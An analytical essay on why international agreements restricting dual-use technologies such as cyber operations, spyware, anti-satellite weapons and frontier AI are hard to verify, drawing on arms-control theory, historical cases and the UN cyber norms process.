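# International norms for dual-use technology: private ownership, weak verification and the prospects for frontier AI

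## What is an international norm, and which technologies are at issue?

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. Some norms are old and undisputed, such as the immunity of medics in war. Others exist mainly on paper, including much of what states have agreed about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Russia first proposed a treaty on cyber arms at the United Nations in 1998 (Ruhl, Hollis et al., *Cyberspace and Geopolitics*, 2020). Governments have negotiated about hacking ever since, and more recently about spyware, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence, but most of the resulting texts are voluntary.

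### Norms and the instruments around them

*Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) uses the definition scholars now usually adopt, that a norm is what a group collectively expects of actors who share "a given identity", such as being a state. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis 2016) splits this into four parts. If the norm is that states do not damage each other's power grids in peacetime, then states are the group it applies to (the "identity") and leaving the grids alone is the behaviour. There must also be some basis for calling the damage improper, which may be law, politics, professional standards or culture. Finally, states must actually expect this behaviour of one another.

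The people who draft a norm cannot make others accept it. Finnemore points out that the United States did not create a norm just by speaking out against hacking foreign companies for commercial gain. One began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 group of large economies agreed.

UN diplomats use the word "norm" more loosely. The eleven cyber "norms" that a UN expert group drew up in 2015 are written clauses, which *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes as voluntary and non-binding. Such a clause is called a norm whether or not anyone obeys it. Ruhl and colleagues therefore distinguish "aspirational norms" from actual ones, which is useful because the number of agreed texts is a poor guide to conduct.

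Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles. A principle states a goal and can leave open who must do what about it, whereas a norm ties a particular actor to a particular behaviour. "AI should be safe" would be a principle. If states came to expect each other to tell their neighbours before testing an autonomous weapon near the border, that would be a norm. Governments often find principles easier to sign because nobody can easily catch them breaking one.

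International law obliges states that join a treaty to carry it out in good faith. If one of them breaks it, the others can suspend their own obligations, demand reparation or impose sanctions, but there is no world police force to enforce the treaty. Legal force does not guarantee compliance. Finnemore cites Saudi Arabia, which has joined the UN convention on discrimination against women, as an example of how governments limit such commitments with reservations.

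A political declaration is not legally binding, and a government that breaks one risks at most damage to its reputation. The eleven cyber norms have this status. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which contains them, adds that norms are not meant to prohibit conduct that international law otherwise allows. This gives a state some room to argue that an operation it considers lawful falls outside the norm.

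Export controls, by contrast, are national laws that bind the companies and individuals who want to ship a listed item abroad. An exporter who ships without a licence commits an offence at home. States coordinate their lists through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has roots in the Cold War and now also covers some hacking and surveillance software. But each member decides for itself which licences to grant, and one that grants them freely risks little more than complaints from the others.

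Confidence-building measures are steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduce the risk of one state misreading another but do not prohibit anything. The main recent example in the cyber field is a global directory of contact points, launched in May 2024 and described in *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* from IDSA, an Indian defence research institute. Participation is voluntary. If a listed official does not answer during a crisis, the caller learns something about the other government but has no further remedy.

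Voluntary texts are attractive partly because treaties are slow and, in the United States, need the Senate's approval. According to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, the United States also did not want binding rules in the early years because it thought itself ahead in cyber operations and wanted to keep its freedom of action, while Russia and China wanted a binding treaty primarily to constrain the United States and its allies.

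### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes the three-stage life cycle usually used to explain how an expectation becomes general.

In the emergence stage, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some accepted practice is wrong. One example is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker behind the Red Cross, who campaigned over the treatment of the wounded in war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and usually written rules that define a violation.

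If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows. More states then adopt it even without domestic demand, because they want other governments to see them as legitimate, because they want to belong, or because their leaders care what others think of them. Praise, censure and sometimes sanctions push slower states to adopt it too. In the final stage, internalisation, the norm is so familiar that officials no longer debate whether to follow it.

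The evidence for a tipping point is historical, and the authors call their hypotheses about it tentative. They suggest that tipping rarely occurs before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed over the next twenty years. About 60 states supported the ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and by their count 124 states had joined the treaty that December.

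It matters which states adopt a norm as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call states critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support for the ban counted for more than that of a country that had never made or used one. The ban still spread without the United States. It is much more doubtful that a norm could spread without a leading producer if only two or three countries led in the technology. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

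### The trouble with secret capabilities

All of this depends on being able to see what states do. Finnemore and Sikkink recognise a breach by the disapproval it draws, and they look for evidence of a norm in the excuses that governments offer. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, it showed that it knew of a norm against them. A government that has hidden code in a rival's network offers no such explanation, because it does not admit to the act. Restraint is just as hard to see, and a state gets no praise for declining to use a tool that others don't know it has.

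Silence is ambiguous too. A fully internalised norm provokes no comment, and neither does a breach that nobody has discovered.

In Lawfare's *Snowden Disclosures and Norms of Cyber-Attacks*, Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman argues that officials can discuss rules for secret activities only in general terms, and that agreement is hard to reach without discussing detailed cases. Once they have agreed, secrecy makes it hard for anyone to demonstrate compliance. According to a Hoover Institution article written after the hack of Sony that the US government attributed to North Korea, security norms grow mostly out of practice. A state acts and defends what it did, and other governments accept or reject the defence. This works tolerably well for open acts, such as sending tanks across a border, but in a covert operation the parties may not agree on what happened, let alone on whether it was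 allowed.

As a remedy, both pieces propose that the United States be more open about its own practice. Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency forced some of that openness. They gave diplomats something concrete to discuss, but they also exposed American spying on Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, which blurred the distinction the United States was trying to draw between legitimate espionage and commercial theft.

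Finnemore and Hollis are less worried about secrecy, which they argue probably does more harm to enforcement than to the creation of norms. People already agree that sneak attacks are wrong, states were staging false-flag attacks long before the internet, and investigators are getting better at attribution (working out who carried out an operation).

This seems right for acts that everybody condemns. It helps less with conduct that states dispute, such as espionage or quietly preparing access to a rival's networks, which many governments do themselves and would rather not discuss. In these cases, practice may set the standard without any negotiation. *The unexpected norm-setters* argues that when intelligence agencies carry out operations, they signal that such conduct is at least tolerable, and so create norms for everyone else.

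Finnemore and Hollis expected enforcement to be the difficult part, and there is little record of it. Ruhl and colleagues, reporting on a 2019 workshop of officials and experts, found that states had publicly called out perceived violations in only a few of the most egregious cases. States did seem to refrain from tampering with financial data. The norm against attacking critical infrastructure looked weaker, and Russia reportedly attacked Ukrainian infrastructure after its expert had joined the consensus on the 2015 list of norms.

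### The technologies

Four technologies, or families of technology, recur in these negotiations. They differ in who owns them and in how much an outsider can see.

Cyber operations are actions that break into, disrupt or damage another party's computer systems. Governments have never had a monopoly on the means to carry them out, and Finnemore contrasts them with nuclear weapons in this respect. The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025) records that a number of states are building cyber capabilities for military purposes, and that some non-state groups have shown abilities once available only to states.

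Commercial spyware is software that a company sells, usually to governments, for secretly reading a target's phone or computer. Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group, is the best-known product. Spyware is part of a wider market in what diplomats call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which also include undisclosed software flaws and hackers for hire.

Under the most common definition, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. States have not yet agreed on a definition.

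Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop them, and the same model may write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign network. A model at the frontier this year will probably have fallen behind in a year or two, though it will still be as capable of harm, so a rule that listed particular models would soon omit the most capable ones.

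| Technology | Who owns it | Who uses it | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | States, companies and criminal groups; much of the network they cross is private | Armed forces, intelligence agencies, their proxies, criminals | Damage or intrusion, often late; the author only through forensics and intelligence |
| Commercial spyware | Private vendors | Mainly police and intelligence agencies | Traces on victims' devices, company records, leaks; seldom the contract or the full list of targets |
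| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces, which buy from defence companies | Armed forces | The vehicle or missile; not how much its software decides |
| Frontier AI | Mostly private companies | The public, businesses, governments and armed forces | Released models and large data centres; not unreleased models or most of what customers do |

The right-hand column largely determines how far verification is possible. Verification means checking whether a party does what it promised, by inspection, technical measurement or intelligence. It is broader than attribution, which starts from an incident somebody has already noticed. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to count the software flaws in an agency's files or to check whether a drone on a runway needs a human to approve each shot. Frontier AI is a mixed case. Training the largest models takes a great deal of compute (chips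 and the data centres that house them), and a big data centre is hard to hide, but it is difficult to observe what runs inside.

Along with visibility, two other properties of a technology affect whether states will accept limits on it. Distinguishability is how easily an inspector can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely a state relies on it across its armed forces and economy.

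### Three kinds of forum

The choice of forum considerably influences what states can agree on. In a consensus forum, any participating state can block a decision. The UN working group on cyber security, which ran from 2021 to 2025 and was open to every UN member, operated this way. Consensus keeps rival states in the negotiations but weakens the content of what they agree. Kastelic lists new norms that states proposed during those four years but that lacked the support to reach the final report, and Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, found that meaningful language in the report had been watered down. In return, the agreements are durable. In the 2025 report, states reaffirmed the earlier consensus reports, and they are continuing the work in a permanent body that replaces the working group.

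A like-minded coalition is a group of states that adopts a text without waiting for those that object. It can ask more of its members, but it leaves out the states whose conduct may matter most. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in 2018 with nine principles. By January 2020, Ruhl and colleagues report, 76 countries and 631 companies had signed, but the United States, China, Russia and India had not.

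Coalitions can still influence states that have not joined them. The United States, for example, adopted a policy of forgoing anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula without joining the ban. Coalitions can also become rival blocs. Finnemore contrasts the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes free expression on the internet, with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose norms are meant to limit subversive speech online.

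Scholars disagree about whether coalitions produce deeper commitments. Finnemore expects a small, like-minded group such as NATO to achieve more far-reaching cooperation, whereas Ruhl and colleagues think coalitions are better at broadening support and small, exclusive groups are better at deepening commitments. Differences in how coalitions admit members explain most of this disagreement. Anyone willing to endorse the Paris Call could sign it, and when the Chinese company Huawei did so, some workshop participants wondered how sincere the signatures were. A coalition that vets its members can demand more of them. Many coalitions are also informal, with no founding treaty or secretariat and a changing membership, which makes them somewhat less durable.

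A bilateral forum is a standing or occasional channel between two governments. Two rivals can use it to discuss matters that neither would raise in a large multilateral meeting, and they need only each other's consent. However, it excludes other states and is usually less durable, since it rarely survives once either government is unwilling to use it. Other states can still adopt what the two governments agree. After the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to hack for commercial advantage, China made a similar agreement with Britain, and the G20 endorsed the same prohibition that November.

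## Why is dual-use technology hard to restrict by agreement?

Rivals who agree to limit a weapon each need a way to check that the other complies. The obvious way is to send inspectors, but inspectors usually learn more than whether the other side is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states mostly arm without agreed limits. The lack of agreements seems odd, because arming is expensive (about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output) and two rivals could often reach the same result for less money by negotiating.

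### Transparency against security

They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can always let the other side in to look. States refuse to do so, in their view, because an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base, and perhaps what other forces are there.

The model is a game between a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. In each round, the rival either offers to settle their dispute or takes a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, accepts or rejects any offer, and then decides whether to invest secretly in new arms. If the investment succeeds, everyone sees the new arms and the state can demand better terms. If it fails, the rival may still notice the attempt, and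 is more likely to if the state allows monitoring.

Without a deal, the state arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that it stays closed because openness would leave it worse off in a fight. It is not trying to hide the arming, which the rival expects anyway.

Now suppose the two sides make a deal without inspections, so that the rival relies on its own spies and satellites. The arming state will comply if

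δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The term in square brackets is the chance that a state that cheats loses its reward, either because its new arms appear or because the rival catches it first. On the right, G is how much better off the state would be with the new arms than if the rival caught and punished it, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts payoffs that come a round later.

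The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum rises if the state could arm quickly or if the new arms would greatly shift the balance of power. Dual-use technology makes the minimum harder to reach, because a spy who finds a factory may not be able to tell what it is for.

Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. This limit is the security requirement, and a deal with inspections is possible only if the limit is above the minimum openness needed for transparency.

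If inspections revealed only whether a side was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime. This assumes that each side knows everything about the other's position except whether it is secretly arming, and real governments know less than that.

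How much the two requirements conflict depends on what the agreement limits and which countries it binds. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors need to visit only a handful of sites. Bomb-making is a small activity that could be hidden on many military bases as ordinary explosives testing. Inspections also reveal less new information about a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants, since outsiders already know much of what an inspector would find.

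### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension alone. It had missed most of the biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

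Convincing inspections in Iraq would have had to cover the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal such work. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also handled his personal security. The United States was meanwhile trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

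Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off, which is a strong claim. A government that had spent years trying to remove Saddam might still have wanted him gone even if inspectors had searched every palace and found nothing.

The interwar case is more persuasive, because the same governments succeeded in restricting one kind of weapon but not others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscription let a country expand its army quickly and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

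Inspections could have dealt with this, as Allied supervisors had shown in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it did not want France, which counted on a British guarantee against Germany, to find out. The United States worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

Both superpowers recognised the problem early in the Cold War. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but the disclosure of American secrets more likely. Most of the later agreements covered weapons that each side could count by satellite. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was an exception. It eliminated a class of land-based missiles on mobile launchers, and satellites were not enough to verify this because the launchers could move at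 night. American negotiators at first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, until their own government realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides signed only after agreeing on much narrower inspections.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in important places, but not how much of the spending it caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases for their variety, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the trade-off decides the outcome elsewhere.

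### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, asked which technologies this problem affects most. Their framework uses two properties, distinguishability and integration. Hickey (2024) later applied the framework to AI in *The GPT Dilemma*.

Distinguishability, or how easily military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart, determines how much monitoring a deal needs. It depends on physical features, such as a warship's guns, on whether the two versions share a production process, on whether armed forces deploy the technology in a recognisable way, and on how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. Integration, or how widely the technology is used, determines how much harm the monitoring does, because an inspector who examines one use of a cheap and versatile technology also learns about many others. Vaynman and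 Volpe call technologies with few uses "niche", however powerful they are.

They tested this on every technology they could identify as a weapon, or a vehicle for weapons, in the modern era. The list has 24 technologies and yields 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time. Long-range rockets, for example, count as hard to distinguish before 1970 and easy afterwards.

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
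|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles to checking them | 16 episodes, including warships. Many agreements, with no inspections or tightly limited ones |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, including space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

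Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on the missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet missile force. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. The superpowers then agreed to limits without any inspections in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

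Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to better satellites. The later study, which Vaynman also co-wrote, attributes it more to the change in the rockets, and cites a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasized the visible differences between the two kinds of rocket. Both explanations can be true, since satellites were still needed to photograph the silos. The second is less encouraging for a new technology, because a better sensor helps only if there is a difference to detect.

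Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet most states have accepted inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear plants are isolated from everything else, so an inspector in a reactor hall learns very little about a country's tanks. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal its nuclear know-how, but it raised no concern about secrets outside the civil nuclear industry.

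Navies use warships for many purposes, and inspecting a shipyard to check one vessel would have revealed a great deal about others. But heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a merchant ship, so the interwar powers could monitor naval limits with spies instead of shipyard inspections.

Anti-satellite weapons are the main example of a failure to restrict dual-use technology by agreement. The superpowers tried to restrict them in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The United States replied that the shuttle was civilian, but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information revealed by inspecting space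 systems could create "an unacceptable risk".

Poor relations between the superpowers do not fully explain why the anti-satellite talks made so little progress. The two countries signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, while those talks were stalled, and worked out elaborate missile inspections for the INF Treaty in the same year that the third round of anti-satellite talks began. The purpose of some space technology is still ambiguous. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) gives the example of a robotic arm that is meant to remove debris but could also damage another country's satellite.

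The other episodes in this group are cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern fits the theory well, but Vaynman and Volpe coded the episodes themselves, and they concede that several episodes, including hypersonic vehicles and early firearms, neither support nor contradict their expectations. They also declare a "dead zone" for arms control on the basis of only five episodes.

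### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the two properties combine. Suppose cheating gains a state 10 if nobody notices and loses it 15 if the other side notices. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is no longer worthwhile once 15p is at least 10(1 − p), so p must reach 0.4. Suppose also that the deal is worth 6 to the state, before accounting for any secrets inspectors might learn.

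Let m be the intensity of monitoring, from 0 (none) to 1 (inspectors everywhere). If the technology is easy to distinguish, the probability of detection is 1.6m, capped at 1, so a probability of 0.4 requires m = 0.25. If it is hard to distinguish, the probability is only 0.5m, and reaching 0.4 requires m = 0.8. The state's loss from exposed secrets is 5m if the technology is niche and 20m if it is integrated.

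| Technology | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost of lost secrets | Deal worth 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 0.25 | 1.25 | Viable |
| Distinguishable, integrated | 0.25 | 5 | Viable, just |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 0.8 | 4 | Viable |
| Indistinguishable, integrated | 0.8 | 16 | Fails |

Either drawback is tolerable alone, but their effects multiply when combined. The example is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the inspecting side may break the deal to exploit what it has seen. The example treats that danger as a fixed loss per unit of monitoring.

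The deal in the failing case could work if the penalty for cheating were higher or if inspections revealed less. The state can accept monitoring of at most 0.3, where the deal breaks even (20 × 0.3 = 6), but the probability of detection is then only 0.15. Deterring cheating at that level would require raising the penalty from 15 to about 57. Alternatively, if less revealing inspections reduced the harm from lost secrets from 20m to 7.5m, the deal would break even at the full monitoring level of 0.8.

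### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the category of technology for which agreements fail. The differences between military and civilian AI systems are likely to be hidden in their code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. Armed forces and companies will also use AI so widely that governments will fear even a limited inspection could expose other weapons or commercial products. They conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

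The reasoning is plausible, but the historical data support it less than they might seem to. The 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them, so a lack of agreements would prove nothing. Much of military AI is of this kind, so the forecast extends the theory to a kind of technology on which nobody has tested it.

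Hickey, who works at OpenAI, agrees that general-purpose AI models are highly integrated, but argues that distinguishability varies with the stage of development. Data and algorithms are broadly useful, so an observer can learn little from them about what a model is for. Compute is the most promising input for distinguishing military from civilian uses, although the chips that run a climate model can also run military simulations. After training, much depends on how a company deploys the model and how costly it would be to adapt it for an army. If Hickey is right, some stages of AI development may be easier to restrict than others.

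### Restricting behaviour instead: the anti-satellite pledges

For technologies in the cell where agreements fail, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict observable actions rather than ownership. States then don't have to inspect laboratories or decide whether a satellite is a weapon. But other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

States have tried to restrict anti-satellite missile tests through pledges. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own defunct satellites with a missile. The following April, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly at their target from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. Nine other states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, joined before the end of 2022, according to *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite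 tests* (2023). Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* counts 37 countries besides the United States by January 2025.

A breach of the pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests would be very hard to hide. The Russian test left more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track, and US Space Command counted over 1,500 of them on the first day. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* adds that identifying a missile test that destroys something in orbit doesn't require a definition of a space weapon, the issue over which most other proposals fail. Verification also reveals no secrets, because no inspector has to enter any country's territory.

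Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, and three of them, Russia, China and India, have not joined the pledge against such tests. When Britain and South Korea joined, Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* noted that the United States was the only participant that had shown it could destroy a satellite. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the pledge. SpaceNews (2023) gives the vote as 155 to 9, with Russia and China against and India among the nine that abstained.

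The United States also gave up little. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the pledge does not stop it from developing anti-satellite missiles or using them in a war. It can also maintain the underlying skills by other means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile defence interceptors use largely the same technology, and that a satellite on a predictable orbit can be an easier target than an incoming warhead. The pledges show that states can write a rule whose breach everyone would see, but they are weak evidence that such a rule restrains anyone, since most of the states that joined could not have broken it and the United States, which could, had little reason to.

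The rule also covers only the way of attacking a satellite that leaves the most debris. Reuters reported in *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) that China tested a weapon in orbit in late October 2026 and left no dangerous debris. Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*, which relays a later Reuters report, describes a satellite that fired a projectile towards a missile launched from the ground. It is not known whether the projectile hit. China has not made the pledge, but a state that had could have run the same test without breaking it. The public heard about the test only weeks later, from unnamed sources. The United States had disclosed in September that it has weapons in orbit.

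The American offer was also partly tactical. For years the United States had opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty against placing weapons in space without proposing an alternative, and the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how this left it on the defensive in UN votes. Offering rules on behaviour gave it a proposal of its own. Russia and China still want the treaty, and after the October test a Chinese spokesperson again called for a legally binding instrument, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side offers rules only where it would give up little that it values, which seems right.

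The pledge is not secure in the United States either, because it has never become law and any administration can drop it. In July 2026, American diplomats listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them. In 1985, Congress did bar tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them, but a year later President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

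Cyber operations and uses of AI leave no physical debris for others to detect. Unless the damage is obvious, secrecy would therefore weaken a rule on how AI is used, as it already weakens the cyber norms.

### Other explanations for failure

States may not want limits. A state that expects a weapon to give it an advantage has no reason to restrict it, and can use the difficulty of verification as a respectable excuse. In a statement to a UN committee in October, the United States (2025) rejected binding rules on weapons in space as "unverifiable". It was also planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in orbit, for which President Trump had committed $175 billion. A government in that position would probably oppose a ban even if compliance could be verified.

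Public statements such as the 1984 report to Congress are therefore weaker evidence for the theory than internal papers. The 1978 talks are better evidence, because senior officials in the Carter administration thought verification would be extremely difficult even though the administration had made a verifiable ban its official policy.

Unequal power may also make agreement difficult. Many scholars think that rivals accept limits only once they are roughly equal, and China seems unwilling to discuss its nuclear forces until it has caught up with the United States. In the best-known case, the effect of parity is hard to separate from the effect of technology, because the superpowers reached nuclear parity at about the time that their missiles became easy to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity may be necessary, but they argue that even between equals, a deal on missiles would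 be much easier than one on cyber weapons.

States may also avoid agreements because they do not know what a new technology will be able to do and want to keep their options open. This is a reasonable explanation for the early years of any technology, and perhaps for AI now. But it is only part of the explanation, because negotiators can write agreements that allow for later revision, and states have failed to limit some technologies they understood well.

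Some earlier scholars mainly blame domestic politics, especially hawks who reject any agreement as too easy to cheat on. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks have a case only because the trade-off keeps inspections weak. Vaynman (2026) argues that domestic politics can also make an agreement possible, because a change of leader or a period of unrest makes a rival's intentions less certain. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with a lightly monitored deal, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification.

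Technology seems to limit what states can verify, but politics has more to do with when they try. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, when the first round of talks failed. Between those years, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence.

### Designing inspections that reveal less

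The INF negotiators also changed the inspections, which suggests that the trade-off depends partly on engineering. The United States dropped its demand for access to every missile site and asked for access to one production facility instead. It also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both governments knew that this would miss some violations but judged that it would catch enough of them.

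Negotiators can also choose where inspectors go. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because visits there could have helped the United States plan an attack. Inspectors of chemical plants work under similar limits, known as managed access, which let a site protect its secrets while showing that it complies.

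Another option is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. In theory this removes the trade-off completely, but it works only if both sides believe that the monitor is impartial and that the other side's spies have not penetrated it. After the experience in Iraq, a government has good reason to doubt that the monitor is free of spies.

Vaynman and Volpe score each technology as high or low on their two properties, which makes the barrier look more fixed than this history suggests. A technology that they class as hard to restrict could become easier to restrict if someone found a way to check only the fact that matters. But the INF sensor had an advantage that an AI inspector might lack. The banned and permitted missiles were different objects, and a machine at the factory gate could measure the difference. Two copies of an AI model, one working for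 a bank and the other for an army, may be identical, in which case an inspector would have to find out what each is doing.

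## What have consensus talks at the UN achieved on cyber operations?

Since 1998, the UN talks on cyber operations have produced eleven voluntary norms, a common position that international law applies online, a directory of officials to contact in an emergency and, this year, a permanent forum. They have never led to inspections or limits on hacking tools. Every step needed consensus, which helps to explain why rival governments accepted the results and why the results have so little to do with spying and attack.

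### From a Russian proposal to eleven norms

Russia's 1998 proposal did not win consensus in the First Committee, the General Assembly committee for disarmament and security, so Russia suggested a group of governmental experts instead. Such a group studies a difficult subject and makes recommendations to the Secretary-General. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in RUSI's *UN Norms* that the first group, in 2004, failed because the United States opposed it.

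Five more groups followed. The second, in 2009–10, agreed on little more than a programme of work covering norms, confidence-building measures and capacity building, which means helping countries to improve their cyber defences. Capacity building was included because the South African expert insisted on it. The third affirmed in 2013 that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. The fourth wrote the eleven norms in 2015. The fifth ended in 2017 without a report, and the sixth explained in 2021 how states might carry out the norms.

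The General Assembly created a second process in 2018, when it adopted both an American resolution that continued the expert groups and a Russian one that created a working group open to every UN member. That group reported in 2021, and a second working group ran until July 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, counted 3,210 statements by states over the second group's eleven sessions. The group agreed on three progress reports, a final report and a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

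Lewis calls the 2015 agreement the high-water mark of the UN talks, and for the norms this is clearly right. States have since added guidance and new institutions, but they have not added to the eleven norms. During the second working group, states proposed norms on access to information technology and on countermeasures, but neither won consensus. The list also predates most government concern about cloud computing and AI.

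### What the norms ask of states

| Type | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint (3) | Not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public; not harm another state's computer emergency response teams; not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts |
| Cooperation (3) | Work with others on stability; exchange information on criminal and terrorist use; answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
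| Security at home (3) | Protect its own critical infrastructure; keep supply chains sound and curb the spread of malicious tools; encourage people to report software flaws |
| Judgement and rights (2) | Consider all the relevant information about an incident; respect human rights online |

A careful government would do most of the things on the list anyway. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, dismisses the list as "perfunctory, self-evident truths". This is a little harsh on the three restraints, because governments that follow them must give something up or take on an awkward duty.

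But the restraints have gaps. The infrastructure norm applies only to activity that violates international law and intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its operation. A state that breaks into a foreign power company's network and waits, without damaging anything, can argue that it has not violated the norm.

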